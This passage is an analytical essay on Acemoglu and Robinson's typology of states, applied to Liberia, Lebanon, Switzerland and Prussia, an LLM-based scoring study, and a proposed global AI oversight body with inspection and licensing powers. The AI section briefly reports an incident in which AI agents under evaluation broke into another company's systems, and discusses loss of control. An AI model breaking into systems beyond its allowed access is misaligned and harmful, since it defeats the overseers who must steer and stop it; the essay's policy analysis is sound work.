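An ineffective office can still have a lot of power over the people who need it. The sociologist Javier Auyero spent six months observing the city of Buenos Aires's main welfare office. His book *Patients of the State* describes poor people waiting for long periods without knowing when, or whether, they will get help. He argues that the waiting teaches them to be patient and compliant, so that they become "patients of the state" rather than citizens. This is domination by Philip Pettit's definition, even if every official is polite, because the applicants depend on decisions they cannot predict or challenge.

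### Liberia: a government with excellent paperwork

Black Americans, many of them former slaves, founded Liberia in the 19th century. They and their descendants were a small minority, but they governed the country until Samuel Doe, an army sergeant, seized power in 1980. Doe gave important posts to people from his own ethnic group, the Krahn. In his first year, the wages of the lowest-paid government workers rose by 300%. The economy then shrank, and two civil wars followed between 1989 and 2003.

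Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former banker and UN official, won the presidency in 2005. According to the BTI, a German index that tracks political and economic change, a UN mission with up to 15,000 military personnel supported her, and her government strengthened the public service from a very low level. Her government also set up controls on timber and diamonds, which had helped pay for the wars, and the UN lifted its sanctions on both.

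Coleman and Spatz describe the systems of this period as robust on paper but never strong or fully independent in practice. Deals over natural resources had oversight committees, boards, agendas and minutes. Officials could follow every step and still use a deal for private gain, and the paperwork made this harder to notice, so the reforms may have made corruption more sophisticated without reducing it much.

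Scholars disagree about whether Liberia's state failure is rooted in its history. Gerdes (2013) rejects this view and sees that history as an unusually fast process of state formation. If this is right, the wars probably explain more of Liberia's present weakness than the country's origins do.

### Recognition without control

Liberia's government kept its place in the UN throughout the wars, although for long periods it controlled little beyond the capital. The political scientists Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg explained this kind of survival in *Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (1982). Many African governments had gone through coups and rebellions since independence, yet no country had broken up or been forcibly absorbed by a neighbour.

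Jackson and Rosberg distinguished empirical statehood, which means that a government controls its people and territory, from juridical statehood, which means that other states accept it as sovereign. European rulers had usually needed control to get recognition. In Africa after 1960 recognition came first, and governments kept it whether or not they gained control. In 1964 African leaders agreed to respect the borders they had inherited, which made it very hard for rebels to win a country of their own. Biafra, which broke away from Nigeria in 1967, gained recognition from only five states and surrendered in 1970.

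Recognition is valuable to whoever holds the capital. A recognised government can borrow, receive aid, sell mining rights and buy weapons legally. It is also much safer from conquest. The Great Elector of Brandenburg had to tax and arm his territories or risk losing them to a neighbour, whereas a modern president can leave a province ungoverned for decades and other states will still recognise it as part of the country.

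This explains Liberia better than Colombia. Colombia's state was weak long before the UN existed, and in 1903 the country lost Panama to a revolt that the United States supported. Its tax revenue was still tiny nearly seventy years later, so the danger of losing territory did not push Colombia to build a stronger state, as it had pushed Prussia. Domestic causes probably matter more in Colombia.

### Copying the form of institutions

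Foreign governments have spent billions trying to give weak states more capacity. In *Looking Like a State* (2013), the development researchers Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews tried to explain why these efforts so often failed. They argued that a government can gain money and legitimacy by copying the form of institutions that work elsewhere, without doing what those institutions do. They call this isomorphic mimicry, an idea borrowed from biology, where a harmless snake may escape attack because it looks like a venomous one.

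Donors reward mimicry because form is much easier to see than function. A donor can confirm in a day that a parliament has passed an anti-corruption law, but may need years to find out whether officials obey it. A ministry that gets the law passed therefore receives its next grant, while one that admits it has nobody who can investigate corruption may not, and these incentives are the same for honest and dishonest reformers.

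Donors can also do harm by asking for too much too soon, which Pritchett and his colleagues call premature load bearing. If a new police force has to apply a full modern legal code before its officers can reliably investigate a theft, they will learn to ignore the code. Pritchett's team estimated that at recent rates of progress Liberia would take many decades to reach India's level of capability, and thousands of years to reach Singapore's.

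Copied institutions can still be useful, though. A law that the state cannot yet carry out may give people something to organise around. After 2011, Colombia's displaced families had a legal claim to their land and could demand that officials honour it, even if few got the land back.

### When recognition grows faster than capacity

Spruk's 2026 model of two divided elite blocs combines several of these ideas. In the model, R is a polity's stock of recognition and K is its stock of capacity. Capacity includes control over armed force, tax collection, administration and credible law. These elements support each other, since a court can do little without police, and police need wages.

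A polity is in what Spruk calls nominal statehood when

R ≥ R̄ and K < K̄

Here R̄ is the minimum recognition needed for other governments to take a claim to statehood seriously, and K̄ is the minimum capacity a viable state needs. Recognition comes mostly from abroad, but capacity has to come from inside, so R can keep rising while K stays flat or falls.

Spruk writes the value that an elite places on the political order as

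U = μR + νK + Ξ

The weights μ (mu) and ν (nu) measure how much the elite cares about recognition and capacity, respectively, and Ξ (xi) is what it gains from controlling its own territory and followers. Unifying the government would raise K but reduce Ξ. If Ξ is large enough, an elite will welcome more recognition but still refuse to unify, even though a working state would make society as a whole better off. Foreign aid also weakens the kind of bargaining over taxes that gave the Estates of Brandenburg their influence, because a government funded by aid does not need its people's consent to raise money.

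Spruk's application of the model to Palestine is open to dispute.

Nominal statehood is a narrower category than the paper Leviathan. Spruk excludes states that are poor or corrupt but have a single army, a working tax system and a continuous administration, so Argentina probably would not qualify. Nominal states in the model also rely on outside support, which fits Liberia better than Colombia, since Colombia funds most of its government from its own taxes. Spruk does not say how to put recognition and capacity on comparable scales, so it may be hard to tell whether a state has crossed the thresholds.

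If the model is right, governments abroad could encourage state-building by making recognition depend more on capacity. They have rarely done so. Somaliland governed itself for more than thirty years with almost no recognition, while Somalia's governments kept theirs even when they controlled very little. But withdrawing recognition from the weakest states would be dangerous, because it is one of the few things that protect their people from stronger neighbours.

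## How well the typology fits the historical record

Acemoglu and Robinson chose most of the countries discussed so far to illustrate particular types, so it is not surprising that the countries fit. Stronger evidence would come from places that started out alike and then diverged as the theory predicts, or from scoring countries by fixed rules and finding that they fall into the right groups. Acemoglu and Robinson attempted such a comparison with Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro, and in 2026 another researcher used AI to attempt the scoring.

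### Three countries with similar beginnings

The comparison uses a method John Stuart Mill set out in the 19th century, which is to pick cases that share as much as possible but ended differently, leaving fewer differences that could explain the outcome. Acemoglu and Robinson pair Switzerland with Prussia because the Swiss cantons and Brandenburg both belonged to the Holy Roman Empire and inherited similar institutions. They pair Switzerland with Montenegro because both were mountainous, had clans and relied on herding. In their account, the main difference around 1600 was how much of a state each place had. Montenegro had none, the Swiss had a weak and decentralised one, and Brandenburg's was stronger.

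The Swiss state began as an alliance of mountain communities. In 1291 men from Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden swore oaths in a meadow above Lake Uri and agreed a charter that bound them to come to each other's aid and set out how to resolve disputes. They also refused to accept any judge who had bought his office or came from outside their valleys, which undercut the Habsburg dukes of Austria, their nominal overlords. Schwyz was already quarrelling with Einsiedeln Abbey over land. When the Bishop of Constance excommunicated the people of Schwyz, they attacked and looted the abbey.

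The Habsburgs tried to help the local lords regain control by force, but the cantons defeated them at Morgarten in 1315 and again at Sempach in 1386. Other communities joined the alliance, which people called the *Eidgenossenschaft*, or "oath comradeship". Delegates from all the cantons met regularly from 1415. The Confederacy was independent in practice from 1499, and the Treaty of Westphalia recognised this in 1648. A modern central state did not form until about 200 years later.

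The oaths presumably made it harder for a man to stay at home when his neighbours went to fight. The cantons that raised the armies also had assemblies in which men took part directly, so winning a war did not shift power away from them. In Brandenburg the soldiers answered to the Elector, and he used them against the Estates.

The comparison between Switzerland and Brandenburg is weakest on its starting date. By 1600 the Swiss had been organising themselves for three centuries and had beaten several Habsburg armies, so their difference from Brandenburg was not small. Acemoglu and Robinson also mention a difference in society rather than in the state: the lands east of Brandenburg had no comparable history of self-governing communes, so their people were easier to dominate.

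Other explanations are possible. Brandenburg is flat and armies crossed it easily, while the Swiss could fight in mountain passes. Montenegro also had mountains, but its main enemy was the Ottoman Empire. With only three countries to compare, almost any of these differences could explain the outcomes. The comparison does show that a country with mountains and clans can develop a capable state, because Switzerland did.

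### Did Switzerland really tax more than Prussia?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a shackled state ends up with more capacity than a despotic one. Their main historical evidence is an estimate that in 1860 Swiss governments collected about 10% of national income in tax, while Prussia collected 5%. The Prussian figure comes from the economic historian Mark Spoerer. The Swiss figure is an extrapolation, because Acemoglu and Robinson could not find out what the cantons collected at the time.

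Acemoglu and Robinson start from Swiss federal taxes, which came to about 1.8% of national income between 1860 and 1880. This is too low for the country as a whole, because the cantons had taxed incomes since 1840 and the federal government did not do so until the 20th century. They use modern data to estimate how much is missing. In 2018, cantons and municipalities collected five times as much income tax from individuals as the federal government did, and about the same amount from companies. In 1965, they collected more than 11 times as much from individuals and four times as much from companies. Acemoglu and Robinson do not spell out the last step, but adding cantonal and municipal taxes of five times the federal figure to the federal 1.8% gives 10.8%.

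These are ratios of local to federal income tax, but there was no federal income tax in 1860. The main federal tax was customs duty, which brought in 7.8 million of the 21.7 million francs of federal revenue that year, or 36%, according to a Swiss statistical table of 1883, *Verhältniss der Zollerträgnisse zu den Bundeseinnahmen*. Much of the rest was probably postage and other charges, so if the 1.8% includes all federal revenue, most of that 1.8% was not tax.

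The federal share of all Swiss taxes in 1915, about 26%, is probably a better guide than the modern ratios. It is much closer in time, covers every tax and comes from a period when the federal government still had no regular income tax. The answer changes a great deal with the method:

| Assumption about 1860 | Swiss taxes as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| Local taxes were 11 times federal taxes (as for personal income tax in 1965) | 21.6% |
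| Local taxes were 5 times federal taxes (as for personal income tax in 2018) | 10.8% |
| Federal taxes were 26% of all taxes (as in 1915) | 6.9% |
| The same, but only 36% of the federal figure was tax | 2.5% |

Prussia's 5% falls inside this range. National income is uncertain as well. Stohr (2016), in *Trading gains*, argues that earlier estimates overstated how rich 19th-century Switzerland was. If the 1.8% relies on one of those estimates, the true share was higher, which would support Acemoglu and Robinson's argument.

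Switzerland's federal government collected 1.8% of national income, so the cantons and municipalities needed to collect only another 3.2% to match Prussia. Switzerland may well have taxed more than Prussia, but the claim that it taxed twice as much is little better than a guess. There is no tax figure for Montenegro. By 1860 Prussia also had a constitution and an elected parliament, so it was no longer a pure case of despotism.

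Present-day taxes fit the theory better, since the high-tax countries of western and northern Europe are nearly all democracies. However, these countries are also rich, and rich countries generally tax more than poor ones.

### Asking language models to place twelve countries

*The Narrow Corridor* does not plot any country's history on its diagram, because that would require judging how strong the state and society were in every period. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) used four models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, to make these judgments.

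For each decade, Songhori first asked the model to list the events and trends that had affected the power of the state or of society. In a second request, he gave the model this list and asked it to score each from 0 to 10. On the state scale, 0 to 2 meant that there was no effective central authority, and 9 to 10 meant that the state could enforce almost anything. On the society scale, the lowest scores were for people with no independent organisations and the highest for people who constantly checked the state. The model also received its own scores for earlier decades, which kept the path consistent but could carry an early mistake into later decades. The exercise took about 1,600 requests and cost roughly $15.

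Most of the twelve countries ended up about where Songhori expected. Britain stayed in the corridor throughout, and France, the United States and India finished in it. China moved into state dominance after 1949 and Iran after 1979. Chile left the corridor with the coup of 1973 and headed back after 1990. The weaker states are more interesting. These are the scores that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave them for the most recent decade:

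| Country | Type Songhori expected | Society | State | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Paper | 6.4 | 5.7 | Lower part of the corridor |
| Zambia | Paper | 5.8 | 6.0 | Inside the corridor |
| Lebanon | Paper | 4.8 | 1.9 | Far below the corridor |
| Somalia | Absent | 4.6 | 2.6 | Far below the corridor |
| DR Congo | Absent | 3.2 | 3.2 | Low on both scales |

Songhori expected Lebanon, Colombia and Zambia to be paper Leviathans, but the three are not close together on the diagram. Lebanon is much closer to Somalia, an absent Leviathan, than to Colombia or Zambia. Songhori accepts that paper and absent Leviathans share the region of the diagram where the state is weak, and that only legal form separates them. Scores for state and society, however accurate, therefore could not distinguish the two types.

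Zambia is the clearest misfit. The models credited it with multiparty elections since 1991 and with rulers who left office peacefully after losing. This is good evidence that Zambians can remove a government, but weaker evidence that the government can run clinics or collect taxes, and in 2020 Zambia defaulted on its foreign debt. Songhori concludes that the models' reading is defensible and that the label may have been wrong. It is also possible that the models credited the state with something society had done.

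### Lebanon's two labels

Songhori calls Lebanon a paper Leviathan because it has a constitution and formal institutions that cannot enforce their authority. Acemoglu and Robinson call it an absent Leviathan. They are describing the same weak state, so they must disagree about what distinguishes the two types.

Lebanon has not held a census since 1932, when Christians made up 51% of the population. A 1943 agreement used that count to divide power. The president is always a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Christians originally received six parliamentary seats for every five given to Muslims. A new census might show that some communities have more power than their numbers justify, so their leaders have a reason not to want one.

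Acemoglu and Robinson describe the result as gridlock. Members of Lebanon's parliament elected in 2009 to four-year terms stayed until 2018. In 2013 they met twice and passed two laws, one of which extended their term. In July 2015 the country's main landfill closed, and rubbish piled up in Beirut because the government had nowhere else to put it. A protest movement called YouStink tried to organise people across communities, but opponents accused it of working for one party or another, or for foreign embassies.

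Acemoglu and Robinson class Lebanon as absent because they think its religious communities keep the state weak, each afraid of what the others would do with a strong one. They attribute a similar fear to the Tiv. But the leaders of Lebanon's communities also sit in parliament and hand out jobs and services, so they profit from the state's weakness much as Colombian politicians do. Hezbollah, a Shia organisation, has had members of parliament and ministers while keeping its own army. Whether Lebanon is "paper" or "absent" depends on whether such leaders count as part of the elite or part of society.

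### How far to trust the scores

Songhori used rank correlation to check Claude's scores against V-Dem, a large database of ratings by country experts. A rank correlation is 1 if two series put the decades in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if their orders are opposite.

For society's power, the two series correlate at 0.89 for China, 0.87 for France and 0.70 for Britain. But if civil society grew in a country over two centuries, any two sensible series will both rise and so correlate, even if they disagree about what happened in each decade. Songhori therefore also compared changes from one decade to the next, which gave correlations of 0.66 for China, 0.40 for France and 0.21 for Britain. For state power, the correlations between these changes were close to zero in most countries, including France (0.04) and Britain (0.07).

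The low figures for the state may be partly due to the V-Dem measure that Songhori used, which covers only how much of its territory a government controls. Even Iran in the 1880s scores near the top, which leaves almost no room to record the later growth of ministries and tax offices. A broader measure might agree better with the models, but until somebody tries one, V-Dem offers little support for the state scores.

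The four models' ratings of changes agreed moderately well. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.68 for the state and either 0.66 or 0.70 for society (the paper gives both figures). Researchers usually treat values above 0.8 as strong and those between 0.67 and 0.8 as tentative. Agreement was much lower in some cases, such as Lebanese society (0.34) and the Indian state (0.16).

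All of this agreement may come from shared sources. Songhori says that V-Dem's ratings were almost certainly in the models' training data, so a model that matches them may be reproducing them. Translating the prompts into Persian, Chinese and three other languages moved the scores by about half a point at most, but this does not rule out that explanation, since a model can draw on the same sources in any language.

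The models' training data probably also included discussion of *The Narrow Corridor*, and Songhori's prompts named the book. In the example that the paper prints in full, Claude listed events in Britain between 1829 and 1838 and added that Acemoglu and Robinson use this period as a case of balanced growth within the corridor. The next request included that note, and Claude scored the decade as balanced growth. The models' placements of the book's own examples may therefore only reproduce Acemoglu and Robinson's own judgments.

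Zambia is more informative than the successes because the models departed from the label Songhori gave it. A stronger test would hide the country's name and the theory, or use invented histories, which Songhori suggests for future work.

### Types assigned after the fact

Prussia is easy to call despotic in hindsight, but a review for the Independent Institute complains that Acemoglu and Robinson never make clear what pulls a society in one direction rather than another. The review also finds their argument circular. If a country needs people who already value liberty and take part in politics before it can build a safe state, then most of what makes the state safe must exist before the state does.

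Acemoglu and Robinson's model makes predictions, which in principle answers the charge of circularity, but nobody has tested them by measuring the strength of state and society in advance and then waiting to see what happened. Researchers could approximate this test by scoring many countries as they were in 1950, using only sources written at the time, and then checking where those countries ended up.

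In *State-in-Society 2.0*, Wang (2021) thinks Acemoglu and Robinson give too much weight to initial conditions. They treat Chinese history since the Qin dynasty (third century BC) as almost unbroken state domination, which leaves out turning points that specialists consider important. Such turning points do not contradict the model, because it allows a large enough shock to move a country from one path to another. But the more often shocks decide the outcome, the less a country's starting point explains.

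### Who counts as society?

Switzerland shows a problem with treating society as a single actor. The men who met in its open-air assemblies had unusually direct control over their governments, and for centuries they kept women out. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, the men voted against admitting women to the assembly as late as 1990, and the federal supreme court, which the canton's women had not elected, had to overrule the vote. On the diagram this is a strong society facing a strong state, but for the women of Appenzell the assembly was the source of domination.

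Acemoglu and Robinson answer that a shackled state loosens the cage of norms only gradually. Swiss history is consistent with this, though the loosening took a very long time. Pierre Lemieux, reviewing the book for the Cato Institute in 2021, points out that the state may tighten the cage instead. Saudi Arabia's rulers enforced religious rules because doing so served their interests, and a government that depends on popular support has a similar reason to enforce whatever the majority believes. So a country's position on the diagram does not show who is free there, and finding out requires looking at the people with the least power.

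Wang also objects to the line between state and society. Officials have families, home towns and business partners, and local notables often collect taxes or keep order for the state. Hezbollah and the nobles of Brandenburg, who sat in the Estates but made a deal with the Elector, both blur this line. Dixit, reviewing the book in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, also asks for a closer look inside both categories. He admires the range of its historical examples but thinks it leaves many questions open.

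Splitting the categories would make the theory more realistic but harder to test. Two players produce three stable outcomes, but five may produce many more, and one could probably find a coalition to explain any of them.

### Foreign powers and firms

Lebanon's politics are hard to explain without Syria, whose troops stayed until 2005, or Iran, which armed Hezbollah. Neither country is part of Lebanon's state or its society, and a patron that funds one side for decades is very different from the passing shocks in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

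Large firms are hard to place in the typology. The East India Company was a private business with shareholders in London, but until 1858 it governed much of India, collected taxes there and had its own army. One could reasonably call it the state in India and part of society in Britain, but that requires choosing which country's point of view to take before applying the typology.

These omissions matter least for countries such as early modern Prussia, where one ruler faced assemblies in his own territories. They matter most for weak states, which by definition have trouble keeping outsiders from interfering. The diagram is therefore least complete for weak states, where it already does not clearly separate two of the types.

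### Can a shackled state stop growing?

Lemieux objects to the successful type as well. If state and society keep growing stronger to match each other, he argues, they must reach a point where the state has total power over society and society has total power to resist it, which is impossible. He borrows a story from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a master lets 100 slaves decide everything about their lives by vote. Each slave controls 1% of every decision, including those about his own life, and is still far from free.

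The contradiction is less serious than it sounds. A tax office can get better at collecting taxes without its officials gaining any right to decide who pays, so capacity and control can both increase. There is also little evidence that shackled states must keep growing. Switzerland and Denmark are both well inside the corridor, yet Denmark takes a far larger share of national income in tax.

Nozick's story is harder to answer. It describes a society that completely controls its government, but in which no individual controls much of his own life. Acemoglu and Robinson would say that rights and courts protect the individual, but their diagram measures only the strength of society as a whole. Their theory also doesn't address how much a state should do. It implies only that people should be able to control whatever the state does. Lemieux, who wants a much smaller state, reasonably finds that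 insufficient.

### What carries over to other institutions

The most widely applicable part of the typology is the distinction between what an authority can do and whether anyone outside it can stop it. This distinction needs no mathematical model, and it fits a company or an international organisation as easily as a kingdom. The histories also give a good reason to ask what each check on power depends on. The Brandenburg Estates had the right to refuse taxes, but it did them little good once the Elector had his own soldiers.

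The idea of a paper Leviathan also applies well to international organisations, as long as it means a gap between formal authority and real ability rather than a place on the diagram. An organisation can have a treaty, a headquarters and regular meetings and still be unable to make anyone comply. International organisations may be especially prone to this because governments can create one by signing a document, before it has staff or money.

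Assuming that strong opposition makes an institution more capable would be riskier. The tax evidence for this is too uncertain, and the prediction depends on opponents responding to each other by building their own capacity rather than obstructing. The claim that institutions settle into one of three stable types is also hard to apply to an international organisation. Acemoglu and Robinson derived it for a state and a people who cannot easily leave each other, while a government can often leave an international organisation or stop funding it. Such an organisation also faces no single "society", so anyone who applies the typology has to name the governments, firms and groups that could refuse it money, inspect its work or withdraw.

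## What a global AI security institution would be and who could check it

Most proposals for a global AI body respond to the danger that people will build AI systems they cannot stop. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel, whose 40 members were appointed by the UN General Assembly, uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. It warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people will keep control of more capable agents. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread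 across borders.

One country can do little about this by pausing alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without restricting anyone else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

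Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, and their paper includes a draft treaty to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. They define this as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the treaty.

### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

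The mildest power is to receive reports. Under the draft treaty, each country would give a technical body a register of its large groups of AI chips and their locations, and update it at least every 90 days. Each country would also have to report any training run above 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP) before it starts. Training is the computation that sets a model's internal numbers, and a floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic.

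A body that sets standards also tells developers how to work. The treaty's technical body would keep a list of approved training methods, and developers could use only those methods in training runs above the reporting limit.

To make inspection possible, countries would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an undeclared cluster of that size could train a modest model of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the treaty's ban on training begins. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the larger clusters, because methods for checking remotely what a chip is doing are still at an early stage.

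Licensing would apply to training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve each run in writing. The upper limit is strict, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

The technical body could also order a pause in training it had already approved if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour. The pause could cover one run or a whole class of runs, and would last until the body judged that training could safely continue. In an emergency, its director-general could change the size limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

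The last power is to have its own computing capacity. A body that trained advanced models could find out what they can do without relying on companies, and it might come to own the most powerful AI in the world. The main text of the treaty does not propose this. Scher and colleagues mention a joint global AI project only as a rival plan, and a globally monitored project as something that might be needed before countries lift the restrictions. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a clearer proposal in 2023 for a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI.

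These powers are only roughly in order. A few hundred chips for testing other people's models would give a body much less power than the right to halt training, while a monopoly on the largest training runs would give it much more.

### What exists in December 2026

The General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025. Its members serve in a personal capacity and write annual reports, which cover only non-military AI. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned in its first report that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

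The panel's work informs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and it does not meet again until May 2027. In September, world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination. In Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed these calls but said the situation required practical solutions.

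National governments have more technical skill than the UN. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests advanced models before and after their release. In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched a network of such institutes to share research and testing methods. China was not among them, and members gained no right to inspect companies in each other's territory.

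The newest proposal is the "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced on 30 November. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on it while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. It has four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
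- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham also offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute, which is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

The Compact is still an aim, and Britain has no comprehensive AI law of its own to offer as a model. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wants an international agreement first. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

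On 29 September 2026, executives of American companies signed a "morally binding" pledge at the White House. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the pledge leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties.

| Power | Who has proposed it | What exists worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | Scher and colleagues; in part, the Manchester Compact | Voluntary disclosure |
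| Set standards | Scher and colleagues; in part, the Manchester Compact | Shared testing methods; standards for discussion |
| Inspect data centres | Scher and colleagues | Nothing |
| License training runs | Scher and colleagues | Nothing |
| Halt training runs | Scher and colleagues | Nothing |
| Hold its own computing power | Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis | Nothing |

Some national and regional laws go further, but no global body can require a developer to tell it anything. The panel and the Dialogue therefore lack even the first power on the list.

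### Capacity: what the body could actually do

The six powers describe what a treaty would allow a body to do. Capacity, the vertical axis of Acemoglu and Robinson's diagram, is what the body could actually do. An AI body's capacity depends mainly on its inspectors, technical skill, money and means of enforcement. A body with the right to halt any training run in the world but only a dozen staff would have great authority and hardly any capacity, much like a paper Leviathan.

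Technical skill may be the hardest of these to keep. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. After two years, a developer would need only about 10²³ FLOP to reach a level that once took 10²⁴, so a fixed limit on computation would allow increasingly dangerous models. Their treaty therefore also restricts research into better methods, which means the inspectors would have to be able to recognise a new method. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. The body would have to recruit from the same small group as the companies it inspects, and those companies can pay very well.

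Under the draft, the United States and China would fund the body and decide how much each pays. Governments would handle enforcement themselves, and could refuse to sell chips to a country that broke the rules, impose sanctions, and eventually use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its AI development. The body would therefore depend on its members for most of its capacity, and they could withdraw both its money and its means of enforcement. The Great Elector's war commissariat, by contrast, collected taxes for him whether or not the Estates approved.

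### Society: who could say no

The "society" around a global AI body would be the outsiders who could restrain it: member governments, courts, companies, researchers and the public in each country.

Governments have the strongest checks. They can vote against a decision, withhold money, keep inspectors out or leave. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would appoint and could recall the director-general, and each could veto any decision of the technical body.

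International organisations usually have immunity in national courts, so a company that thought one of the institution's orders was unlawful might have no court that could strike it down unless the treaty created a tribunal.

Companies run most of the data centres and employ most of the people who understand the models, which gives them many ways to delay an inspection. Because the institution would be inspecting them, a company that resists may be defending the public against an abusive agency or only hiding its own failures. Colombia had a similar conflict of interest, where many of the people who warned against a strong land reform institute owned land they might lose.

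Independent researchers could check whether the body's claims about danger are true, and its own staff could expose abuses. But treaty restrictions on research, which would make the body more effective, would also limit what some of these researchers could study and so make the body's judgements harder to challenge.

The public is furthest from the institution. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. People would then have a role without going through their governments. But like the constitutional checks that Acemoglu and Robinson discuss, an assembly would need people able and willing to defend it, and it is not clear who would do so if the US or Chinese government ignored it.

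### Where the comparison with a state strains

A global AI body would have no citizens, no territory and no power to tax, and its inspectors would always work in somebody else's country. People who disliked its decisions could not vote it out; at best, they could vote out a government that helped run it.

The two axes, capacity and checks, are also less separate than they are for a state. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite and society each build their own strength, but governments would supply both the institution's capacity and the main checks on it. A government that stopped paying would restrain the institution and weaken it at the same time. A stronger check could therefore easily mean a less capable institution, whereas the Red Queen effect depends on both growing together.

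Some members would also be far more powerful than the body. The United States and China have the leading AI companies and large armies, and either could ignore an order. Under the draft treaty, they would also govern the body, at least until they admitted others to its council. American officials might see an institution that can do nothing without their consent. Kenya could join the council's debates only if the two countries invited it, and a Kenyan official might reasonably see a despotic Leviathan run by two foreign powers.

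Some of these governments, including China's, do not answer to their own people. China's government would hold one of the two vetoes, which would restrain the body without giving ordinary Chinese people any influence over it. A board of governments can therefore closely control an agency while much of the world's population has no say in what it does.

### The corridor applied to AI

Other writers have applied Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to AI. A 2026 essay on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, recommended their work as a tool for preventing an AI dictatorship, including one in which a company becomes the dictator.

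*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) is the fullest treatment, though it covers national governments. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks, could push a free country out of the corridor, toward either a despotic or an absent Leviathan.

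AI could lead to despotism by making surveillance easier. Many laws are tolerable because officials overlook small breaches. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police officers often let people do this, but the software made every rolling stop visible to the regulator, and Tesla had to recall it in 2022. Governments could use AI to enforce every rule against people just as strictly. AI could also replace officials and so leave decisions to very few people, who would need less cooperation from everyone else.

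The opposite risk is an absent Leviathan. If citizens, companies and criminals adopted AGI faster than the government did, they could hide their finances from the government and organise against it. Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, human oversight of automated offices and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions.

Because the same technology can push a country either way, their argument does not predict which failure is more likely. Much depends on whether governments or private groups adopt AI faster. In an earlier series of essays, *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond, one of the three, expected liberal governments to grow weaker relative to society, partly because AI would spread faster in the private sector and partly because constitutions restrict governments more than companies. For example, an American court cannot make a defendant testify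 against himself, but an employer might secretly record a worker's face and use AI to look for signs of lying. The first essay compares the spread of such abilities to everyone having x-ray glasses.

In the third essay, Hammond imagined what would happen if the American government hardly changed. In his scenario, its agencies can no longer keep track of the economy by the 2030s, and people turn to private courts, private regulators and eventually private cities. Hammond assumed that the largest models would be easy to control, which looks doubtful after the incidents of 2026. His main warning does not depend on that assumption. He feared that AI would damage governments before superintelligence arrived, just when people would need them most. A global AI body would rely on governments to carry out its orders, so if they lost control of their own companies, the body would lose control of those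 companies too.

Bullock and colleagues discuss only the despotic and absent Leviathans. Those two may be enough for a country that starts with a working state, but an international body could easily begin as a paper Leviathan.

### An imaginary agency

To see how different checks would work, suppose governments set up an agency to prevent loss of control over advanced AI. Representatives of 24 states, including the United States and China, sit on its board. The agency has 500 inspectors, who can enter large data centres in any member country, and it can order a developer to pause a training run.

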